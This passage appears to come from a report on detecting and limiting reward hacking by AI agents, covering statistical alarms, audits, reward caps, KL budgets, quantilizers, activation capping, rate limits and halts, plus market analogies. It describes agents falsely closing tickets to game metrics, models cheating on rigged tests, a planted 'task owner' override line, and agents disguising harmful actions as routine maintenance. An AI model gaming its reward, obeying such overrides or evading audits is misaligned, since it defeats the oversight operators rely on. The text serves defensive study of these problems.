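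A software fault that lasts a week raises reopenings on several days in a row, and this correlation between days makes false alarms more frequent. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM with a limit of 3.5, which should raise a false alarm every 200 observations on average. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the interval shrinks to 38. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's value from earlier days and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

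Underestimating the ordinary variation also causes more false alarms. If the standard deviation is twice what the operator assumed, the same CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 15 observations. Small counts are not normally distributed, so they need a version of the CUSUM designed for counts. For the daily audit of 50 tickets, suppose that an eighth of tickets marked resolved are ordinarily unsolved and the operator wants to detect a rise to a quarter. The formula for counts then gives an allowance of 9.1 unsolved tickets per audit.

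Of the alarm's assumptions, the baseline is the most sensitive to error. If the ordinary reopening rate is 5.25% instead of the assumed 5%, the interval between false alarms falls from 931 days to 142, according to the SAS tables. Constantly re-estimating the baseline would hide slow exploitation, as it does with the quartile rule for jumps, so recalibrating only after a known change, using runs that people have checked, is safer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the detector's AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 after a change in how an agent sampled its replies, and recalibrating on trusted runs of the changed agent raised it to 0.814.

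False alarms also add up across measures. An operator who runs 20 independent CUSUMs, each with a false alarm every 931 days, gets one about every 47 days. Some measures raise false alarms far more often. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The population stability index, a common measure of drift, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on fewer than two with batches of 200. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. That trade-off is well established, although the paper's tables show the same false alarm counts with the standard and stricter thresholds.

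### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Even a well-calibrated CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm. At an average of one every 931 days, the chance of at least one within a year is about a third. An operator whose alarm shuts down a product may want a stronger guarantee, namely that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one with this guarantee.

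Ordinary significance tests raise too many false alarms when they are repeated as data arrive. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that these tests assume the sample size was fixed before anyone saw the data. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on simulated streams of monitoring data for language model products. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated with each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking.

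Such tests work like a bet against the claim that all is well. Suppose the operator claims that at most an eighth of resolved tickets are unsolved, and an imaginary gambler starts with $1. For each audited ticket, the gambler's money doubles if the ticket turns out to be unsolved and shrinks to six-sevenths if it was solved. If exactly an eighth are unsolved, the average outcome is

1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6/7 = 1

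so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites as the basis of such monitoring, then limits the chance that the money ever exceeds 1/α dollars to α. If the operator raises the alarm at $20, the chance of ever doing so falsely is at most 5%, and staff can look after every ticket. If a quarter of the tickets are unsolved, the money typically reaches $20 after about 52 audited tickets, or roughly one day's audit.

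Detection is this fast only if exploitation starts when the betting does. If 30 ordinary days came first, the gambler would lose nearly everything on 1,500 audited tickets and would need about 26 days of exploitation to win it back. The CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, but each reset creates another chance of a false alarm, so it cannot offer a lifetime guarantee. Li's test reduces the gambler's losses by basing each bet on past results, so it bets little while those results look ordinary.

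Both methods go back to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945, which *WATCH* (2025) names as a precursor to its tests for deployed AI systems. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor a deployed model's risk of error. It also bounds the time to detection, but only under some conditions.

An alarm may also go off because the measuring instrument has changed. For instance, the supplier of a language model judge can update it without notice. Li therefore had the judge regularly re-score 200 old items with fixed human ratings. A change in the product can't affect those scores, so any shift must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It needed about 500 items. With fewer old items, it mostly missed the change.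 The support agent's operator could do the same for human auditors by slipping old tickets with settled verdicts into the daily sample.

For many of these tests, the lifetime guarantee holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information while nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tried such a monitor on five forecasting streams, where its alarms controlled updates to the forecasting system. They traced its persistent alarms to the stream of scores, not to how they had built the test. They argue that exchangeability is hardest to achieve in data that depend on the past and in loops where the monitor alters the system it monitors. An operator who retrains a support agent after each alarm creates such a loop. Before relying on the 5%, an operator should run the test on data from a period when staff know that nothing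 was wrong.

### What a clean audit rules out

Audits supply the trustworthy labels that these alarms need, but a clean audit proves less than it may seem to. If a share p of runs contain an exploit, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean checks, the upper limit on the exploit rate is about 1%, so a million runs could still contain 10,000 exploits. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an audit of 300 runs would find no exploits 74% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 60 days of the support agent's daily audit of 50. That result would still be an average over the 60 days, so the audit might have missed an exploit that appeared in the last week.

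The calculation also assumes that the operator draws runs at random and that the auditor recognises every exploit. If the auditor recognises only 80% of exploits, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the agent can tell which runs the auditor will read, the limit doesn't hold for any sample size.

Auditing only flagged runs finds more exploits per hour, but it gives no information about the ones the monitor missed. In the example of a million runs, the 50 missed exploits are among 989,060 unflagged runs, and staff would have to read about 60,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they read 300 and found no exploits, there could still be nearly 10,000 among the unflagged runs, and the monitor would then be catching less than a tenth of all exploits, not 95%. An operator therefore usually has to estimate the detection rate from tests with known exploits, and that rate may not hold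 for new ones.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If checking a single run costs c and missing an exploit costs L, the check pays for itself when the probability of an exploit is above c/L. With a check at $5 and a missed exploit at $200, the break-even probability is 2.5%, so alerts are worth reading when 8.7% of them are real. If a missed exploit cost only $40, the break-even probability would be 12.5%, and the operator should raise the alarm threshold or find a cheaper check.

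For an alarm on a daily figure, the operator weighs false alarms against delay. SAS calls this economic design, which means choosing the settings that minimise long-run average cost. Its tables give run lengths for a CUSUM that detects rises, with an allowance of 0.5. Suppose exploitation begins about once a year, each day it goes undetected costs $1,000, and investigating a false alarm costs $2,000. In each of the last two columns, one of these costs is ten times as high.

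| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 1-point rise | Yearly cost | If a false alarm costs $20,000 | If a day's delay costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | $23,400 | $193,800 | $63,400 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | $12,600 | $68,500 | $70,200 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | $10,600 | $30,100 | $86,000 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | $11,200 | $18,200 | $104,600 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | $12,700 | $15,200 | $124,000 |

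The best limit is 4 with the original costs, at least 6 when false alarms are expensive, and 2 or lower when delay is. Each extra unit of h nearly triples the interval between false alarms but adds only two days of delay. Balancing the two gives a rule of thumb for this allowance and shift:

best interval between false alarms ≈ T × F / (2D)

where T is the number of days between episodes of exploitation, F the cost of a false alarm and D the cost of a day's delay. With the original costs the rule gives 365 × 2,000 / 2,000 = 365 days, which is close to the 335 days for a limit of 4.

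Nobody knows T in advance, and F and D are usually guesses. But the interval grows so quickly with h that doubling or halving any of them moves the best limit by only about 0.7. An operator can therefore choose a reasonable limit from rough estimates.

The operator can also set different limits for different responses. If the alarm is false, an investigation takes only the staff time needed to read some transcripts, while halting the agent leaves 1,000 customers a day waiting for a person. Given the costs in the table, the operator could start an investigation when the sum passes 4 and halt the agent when it passes 6, about four days later on average. These figures assume that exploitation costs the same each day. If it grows while the sum is building up, later days cost more, and both limits should be lower.

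## Caps and limits

Operators and developers can cap the reward a system earns, the optimisation pressure on it, or the actions it may take. Unlike an alarm, which sounds only after exploitation has begun, a cap is a fixed limit that applies from the start, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

### Ceilings on reward

The simplest cap on reward is clipping, which lowers every score r above a ceiling c to the ceiling:

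capped reward = min(r, c)

Suppose the support agent can honestly solve 700 tickets a day, and its operator caps the daily count of tickets marked resolved. The table shows the reward for four days.

| Ceiling | 700 solved, none falsely closed | Day A: 700 solved, 100 falsely closed | Day B: 600 solved, 350 falsely closed | None solved, 1,000 falsely closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 800 | 950 | 1,000 |
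| 850 | 700 | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

With a ceiling of 850, day B's last 100 closures earn nothing, so the agent gains nothing by exploiting further. But an agent that solves 700 tickets can still gain 150 by falsely closing 150 more. A ceiling of 700 removes that gain too, but the agent can then earn as much by falsely closing 700 tickets as by solving them. If false closures are quicker, even a small reward for speed would make them earn more than real solutions. An agent that learned to solve 800 tickets would also earn nothing for the extra 100.

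A cap works best when it applies to each output rather than to the average. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, one output in 1,000 scored 100,000 and raised the average by 100. If no single output can score more than 100, those outputs raise the average by at most 0.1. If the developer instead caps the average at 100, the same exploit still earns the full reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a penalty on KL divergence then favours rarer and more extreme exploits, because once the reward is close to its cap, the policy gains more by reducing the penalty than by raising the reward.

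### Rewards that level off

A reward can also flatten gradually. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model supplies the score. They compare the score r of each reply with the score r_ref of a reply from the starting model, and train on

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

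This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new reply. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the new reply is one point ahead, 0.993 at five points and 0.998 at six. The first point of improvement adds 0.23 and the sixth adds only 0.004.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, on about 33,000 examples. When they used the raw score as the reward, the score kept rising while the model's replies got worse. A lower fixed ceiling on the score reduced this problem. The table compares four kinds of reward on a public benchmark. Another language model judged the trained model's replies against the starting model's, and the results were adjusted for length.

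| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Gradually flattening reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| (Starting model, for comparison) | 50.0% | 899 |

Clipping failed completely here, even though fixed ceilings had helped. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that this ceiling moved. If the ceiling follows the mean, it rises with the scores, as an alarm limit does when the operator keeps updating the quartiles.

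A fixed bound was not always enough either. One bounded curve was nearly flat at first and then rose steeply around three points above the reference, and exploitation still appeared later in training. As with the support agent, a bound still leaves a reward for everything below it.

Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help mainly by stabilising training. Their algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and extreme rewards make its predictions erratic. They prove that if the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the weighted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. They set γ to 0.999, which gives a very loose limit of one million. Limiting the variance also doesn't ensure that high-scoring replies are good.

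The benefit was smaller with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, possibly because it has no critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which restores the differences that the curve had flattened. If half the answers earn 0.993 and half 0.998, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. With a hard ceiling, all answers above it get the same reward, so training does not favor one over another.

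Flattening the reward did little to improve the best version of the model saved during training. It mainly lengthened the period in which both the score and the quality of replies stayed high, which gave a developer more time to stop. How much this matters depends on the model. Without flattening, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma began to exploit the reward after about 10,000 steps on a second dataset, and a 9-billion-parameter version did so after about 1,500. Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse with either reward.

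### KL budgets

A developer can limit how far training moves the policy without changing the reward. Wang and colleagues give the usual training objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the replies. A stricter version, the KL budget, caps the divergence at a fixed number K.

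The budget limits how much more common any behaviour can become. If an action has probability p under the starting policy and p′ under the new one, the KL divergence is at least

p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Suppose the support agent has a budget of 0.1 nats for each refund request. It originally closes 5% of requests without doing anything, and under this budget that share can rise to about 17%. An action it originally takes once in a million requests can rise to about 1.2% of requests, which is 12,000 times as often. The budget therefore restrains common exploits much better than rare ones.

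When scores are heavy-tailed, even a tiny budget allows an enormous average score. Kwa and colleagues use a simplified model to study a policy that has used up its budget while training continues to increase its reward. The policy's exploits become more severe, and either they become less frequent or the quality of its replies falls. An operator who counted exploits could mistake a drop in their frequency for an improvement.

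*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the system still maximises the same faulty metric over a smaller set of policies. The paper argues for correcting the reward itself instead. It notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models omits the penalty, on the argument that good reasoning may require moving far from the starting model.

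The budget also depends on how good the starting policy is. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a penalty of this kind can achieve nearly the best true reward only if either the reference policy or the metric is good enough. Weakening the penalty lets the system exploit the metric again. If the support agent's starting policy already closes too many tickets falsely, a tight budget keeps the agent close to that behavior.

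### Early stopping

Early stopping limits the amount of training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule treats the metric and the true reward as directions and requires an upper limit on the angle between them. In the paper's experiments, it prevented the decline every time but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It tended to give up less reward when the angle was small, meaning the metric was already close to the true reward.

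Few operators know that angle, but they can save versions of the system during training and keep the one that does best on a held-out measure. For the support agent, that is the version with the most solved tickets according to the audit. Choosing the best of ten versions is itself a mild form of optimisation, so the winner's audit result will look slightly better than it should. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the flattened reward levels off, which takes less work to check. In their experiments, the replies were still good at that point.

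*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that general limits on optimisation are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict a system's useful planning as well as its exploits. It is more favourable to training the system only on outcomes within a short horizon, which removes the incentive to set up an exploit now that would raise the reward much later. The support agent, for example, would not learn to make today's tickets hard to reopen in order to improve next week's figures. But a short horizon doesn't discourage false closures, because they improve the figures immediately.

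### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than under a trusted distribution. It takes that distribution, such as the actions human staff would take, ranks the actions by the metric, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. With q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches full maximisation.

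Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1 again. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the resulting limit for every action, including those on the boundary:

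Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

This derivation uses the metric only to choose the top fraction, so the bound holds however wrong the metric is, even if it ranks the most harmful actions highest.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the company's human staff mistakenly promises a refund that costs $500. The expected cost is $0.05 a reply, or $50 a day for 1,000 tickets. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes this mistake at most 100 times as often, which limits the expected cost to $5 a reply, or $5,000 a day. The cost reaches that limit only if every such promise ranks in the top 1%. A system that always chose the highest-scoring reply could make the promise on every ticket, which would cost $500,000 a day.

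*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but searching as hard as possible for an extreme apple might leave only bad ones to choose from.

The bound on each action is much stronger than a KL budget. A quantilizer that diverges from the trusted distribution by 0.1 nats has q = 0.90, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action only to about 1.1 in a million. A KL budget of the same size allows that probability to rise to 1.2%.

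An operator could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by generating 1,000 drafts, ranking them and sending one of the top ten at random. Best-of-100 selection has a similar limit, because a particular reply's chance of appearing among 100 drafts is at most 100 times its original probability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that the expense is hard to justify. Choosing the top hundredth takes about 100 samples but provides only 6.6 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and spending the same money on a larger or better-trained model might achieve more.

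### Objections to quantilizers

The post's main objection is that making a quantilizer more capable also makes it more dangerous. An excellent reply that staff write once in 10,000 times also becomes at most 100 times as common. Reducing q to find better replies weakens the bound by the same factor. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that maximise a metric outright, and that quantilizers make sense where the trusted distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering.

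However, nobody has a fully trusted distribution to start from. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from, and the post considers asking a language model to write as a good person would. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good, or an AI pretending to be a good person. Low values of q make these unlikely cases more likely. For the support agent, transcripts of competent staff would be a better starting point, but a model trained on them would still make errors the staff never made.

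MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disastrous plan needs three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, so that staff would carry out the whole plan one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses one action at a time can make each action 100 times as likely, raising the plan's probability to one in 1,000. If it chose the whole sequence at once, the probability would be at most one in 10 million, but it would need a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain.

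A quantilizer's average net harm can be more than 100 times the staff's when the metric leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the staff's replies do $10 of uncounted good and half do $10 of uncounted harm, so the average net effect is zero. If the metric ranks the harmful replies higher, every reply the quantilizer sends could do $10 of harm. Carey proves that a guarantee based on the net effect requires an upper limit on uncounted benefits. Without that limit, imitation still has a guarantee but quantilization doesn't.

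According to a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the guarantee also disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. The bound on harm actually needs only a finite average cost under the trusted distribution, but an operator can't estimate that average from old transcripts if most of it comes from disasters that have not happened yet.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though the goal was to keep moving without falling. In all three, an agent trained only on the metric exploited it, and the quantilizers achieved better true outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the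 theoretical guarantee applied.

### Activation capping

Developers can also apply a cap inside the model while it works, without retraining it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* does this for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers fitted a probe of the simpler kind, based on average activations, to sentences in which the model moved towards cheating and others in which it explicitly declined to cheat. This gave them a "hacking" direction, v. For each token of the model's reasoning, they took the probe's reading, p, and changed the activations h to

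h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) × v

where τ is the cap. With τ = −4, a token at p = 3 moves back by 7, while a token at p = −6 stays as it is. A lower τ is a stricter cap. The intervention changes only the tokens above the cap, so it should disturb ordinary reasoning less than a constant push on every token would.

The researchers measured cheating on programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution could not pass them. They measured ability on the original versions of the same tasks. Each row of the table covers 60 runs on the altered tasks and 60 on the originals.

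| Intervention | Runs that cheated | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Instructions against cheating | 2% | 77% |

The cap therefore caused little visible loss of capability, but 60 runs are too few to detect a small one. The 90% confidence interval for the uncapped model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, and a measured cheating rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 4%. In another version, the researchers learned the direction by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. Capping along that direction reduced cheating to 0–3%, but the solve rate was only 63–70%.

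Written instructions worked about as well and are much easier to add, but the researchers argue that they are also easier to override. When the researchers added a sentence from a supposed "task owner" telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests, most of the improvement disappeared. The comparison did not include a capped model given the same sentence, so it doesn't show that the cap would hold up better.

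The cap guarantees only that activations at one layer stay below a set limit in one direction. Cheating that uses other activation patterns could continue. The direction also reflects more than honesty, because pushing activations away from it makes the model more inclined to finish and submit its work.

### Limits on action

Rate limits, spending limits and permissions work without access to the model. They also work regardless of what the reward was or how the system learned to exploit it, as long as the system cannot change them.

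Suppose exploitation begins at a certain moment, the alarm sounds after a detection delay, and staff halt the agent after a further response time. If the agent can take no more than a fixed number of actions an hour, then

actions before the halt ≤ rate × (detection delay + response time)

At 200 actions an hour, with a detection delay of 6 hours and a response time of 1 hour, the limit is 200 × (6 + 1) = 1,400 actions. An instant response would prevent 200 of them, while halving the detection delay would prevent 600. The formula assumes every action is harmful, so actual damage may be much smaller.

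The limit depends on how long it takes to detect the problem and halt the agent. The cumulative-sum alarm on reopened tickets took 10.4 days on average to detect 23 false closures a day. Adding 3 days for customers to complain and 1 day for staff to respond gives an average of about 330 false closures before the halt, but some episodes would last much longer. An operator can set a firmer limit by making the agent's access expire every four hours unless someone has checked a sample of its work. The agent can then take at most 800 actions between checks, even if no alarm sounds.

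The same arithmetic applies to spending limits. With a maximum refund of $50, the 1,400 actions could cost $70,000. A total budget of $2,000 a day reduces this to at most $4,000, since a seven-hour episode that runs past midnight can use two days' budgets. A limit on individual refunds alone is easy to evade, because the agent could pay $200 as four refunds of $50. Ten copies of the agent can also spend ten times as much unless they share one budget. A limit on the total does not ensure a sensible allocation either. In BioBlue, a model stayed within the limit of 10 units a step but gave all 10 to one goal.

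### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the rate in the formula but can lengthen the detection delay.

Suppose 1% of falsely closed tickets lead to a written complaint, and staff investigate after the fifth complaint. That takes about 500 false closures. At day B's rate of 350 false closures a day, the fifth complaint arrives after about a day and a half. If the new version handles only 5% of tickets, it arrives after about 29 days, but roughly the same number of customers have been harmed by then. The smaller stage reduces harm only while staff respond. If they need one more day to halt the agent, it falsely closes about 18 more tickets instead of 350.

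A daily audit of fixed size avoids most of this problem. An agent given 5% of the work handles 50 tickets a day. Staff already read that many, so they could check every one. Thorough checking is therefore easiest early in a release, though it can still miss exploits that appear only at scale, for example when many agents share code or memory.

### Halts and rollback

An automatic halt removes most of the response time. With a detection delay of 6 hours and an immediate halt, the limit falls from 1,400 to 1,200 actions. The halt must run outside the agent's control and also stop queued actions and other copies of the agent. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically in a similar way.

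Laboratories can also halt training. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the period before it released GPT-6 Astra, reports that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A halt gives a laboratory time to investigate and add safeguards, but it can't reverse what earlier systems have already done.

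A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. Rolling back GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In that time, an agent working at 200 actions an hour could take 4,800 more, so it may be safer to halt the agent before restoring the old version. The operator also has to choose a version from before the problem started. If exploitation grew slowly, last week's version may also exploit the metric. The date when the cumulative sum was last zero can help estimate when the problem started.

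Restoring an old model doesn't undo everything the faulty one did. Staff can reopen falsely closed tickets if the agent's actions are on record, but they can't unsend a message or easily recover a refund. The operator also has to remove the faulty version's transcripts from the training data.

### When one action is enough

Limits on the number of actions offer little protection if a single action can do most of the damage. If false closures cost $20 each, 1,400 of them cost $28,000. If the agent can also delete the customer database, and losing it would cost $5 million, that one action would do far more harm than all the closures together. At 200 actions an hour, the agent acts every 18 seconds, so the deletion could come long before any alarm. Halving the rate would delay the next action by at most another 18 seconds.

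The operator therefore has to limit the severity of individual actions as well. The agent may not need to delete anything, in which case the operator can withhold that permission. If it does, the system can keep deleted records for 30 days or require a person to approve each deletion. If a check costs $5 and a missed mistake costs $5 million, approval is worth the money when the chance of such a mistake exceeds one in a million. If 1% of the agent's actions need approval, a person has to review only two an hour.

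This works only if the operator can tell in advance which actions are severe. That is fairly easy when the agent has a short list of permitted operations. It is harder when the agent can write and run its own code, because the agent could delete the same records with a script that looks like routine maintenance, and the reviewer might never see it.

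## How markets, evolution and human organisations compare

Markets, evolution and human organisations also reward a number or a trait, and some have been doing so for much longer than AI agents have existed. They differ in what they optimise, what stops runaway exploitation, who notices it and how fast it grows.

| | What was optimised | What stopped the growth | Who or what detected it | How fast it grew |
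|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two booksellers on Amazon, 2011 | Each seller's price relative to the other's | One seller reset its price | A biologist whose laboratory wanted the book | Doubled about every three days |
| US share prices, May 2010 | Each trader's own orders and profits | A five-second halt, then new buyers | An automatic rule at an exchange | Within minutes |
| Ornaments of male birds | Number of offspring | Lower survival | Nobody | Over generations |
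| Teachers in Chicago who altered tests | Pupils' test scores | Effort and the risk of getting caught | Two economists | One test a year |

### Two pricing programs

In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

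0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is the loop gain. If the dearer copy had started at $100, the number of cycles needed to reach the peak would be

log(23,698,655.93 / 100) / log(1.268) ≈ 52

or a little over seven weeks. From the first price that Eisen's laboratory saw, it took only ten more days.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so its price had to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere. Neither seller was trying to push the price into the millions. Given bordeebook's markup, prices would have stopped rising only if profnath had undercut it by more than 21%.

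A ceiling on either price would have stopped both from rising. If profnath had never charged more than $200, bordeebook's price would have settled at $254. The exact ceiling would hardly have mattered, because a price that starts at $100 takes about 10 cycles to reach $1,000 and only about 10 more to reach $10,000. Even a very high ceiling would have stopped the spiral a month before its peak.

Nothing else was going to stop the price rise soon, because an unsold book costs its seller almost nothing and each program followed only the other's price, so the cheap used copies had no effect. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97. If both sellers had kept their multipliers, the price would have passed $1 million again in about 38 days. A reset only delays the problem, as does rolling back an AI model without fixing its reward.

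Eisen doubted that he had found the only such spiral. Pricing experts told Fortune (2020) that competing pricing programs were one of four likely reasons for absurd prices online.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Share trading has had ceilings and floors of this kind for decades, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why their details matter. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% and then recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

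According to the US regulators' joint report, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If the volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, its target would rise from 900 to 2,700. The fund's managers had presumably treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but much of it was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this program caused.

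An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling and soon recovered. Many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The market-wide halt, which required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, was never triggered. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, its thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% stayed in force until February 2013.

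Today's market-wide circuit breakers are triggered when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, unless they are triggered in the last 35 minutes of the day, and the third closes the market until the next day. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that on 9 March 2020 the index fell 7% and triggered a halt less than five minutes after trading opened. The index ended that day down 7.6%, well short of the second threshold.

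Individual shares have their own trading halts. Fortune (2010) describes how one, introduced after the flash crash, protected Citigroup's shares in June 2010. They were trading at about $3.80 when an order came in at $3.31. That trade implied a fall of 12.7%, but the exchange cancelled it and the shares ended the day 5% lower.

The current version of this rule compares a share's price with its average over the previous five minutes, and for the largest shares it usually allows a difference of 5%. This works well against a stray order but not against a steady slide. A share that lost 4% every five minutes would lose 39% in an hour without reaching the limit, because the average would fall with it. The market-wide rule avoids this by measuring from a fixed point, the previous day's close.

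### Whether a limit speeds the fall towards it

Traders know where the limits are, and some economists argue that this makes a halt more likely, an idea known as the magnet effect. Suppose a trader has to sell shares today. Selling at once costs 0.5% because buyers are scarce, while getting stuck in a halt would cost 2%. Waiting is cheaper on average as long as the chance of a halt is below 25%. Above that, the trader sells immediately, which lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

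*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) made an early theoretical case that halts can worsen price swings in this way, by leading traders to trade earlier. It also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders then move to the smaller market, so volatility falls in the main market and rises in the smaller one.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a fuller model of trading in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers ran the model with and without a halt to isolate its effect, and the halt also generally lowered share prices. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) attributed the higher chance of reaching the threshold to the presence of the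 halt itself.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model, and index futures in South Korea also became more volatile near the limit. But researchers can't rerun a real market without the halt rule to see what difference it makes. A market that has just fallen 6% is usually volatile whether or not trading would halt at 7%, so some of the pattern would probably appear anyway.

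In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it fell from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening, and the authorities suspended the scheme. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied those two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and reported failures of the halts. The narrow gap between the limits fits the magnet effect, since traders who had just sat through one halt had good reason to sell before the next. However, investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, and prices might have fallen as far without the halts.

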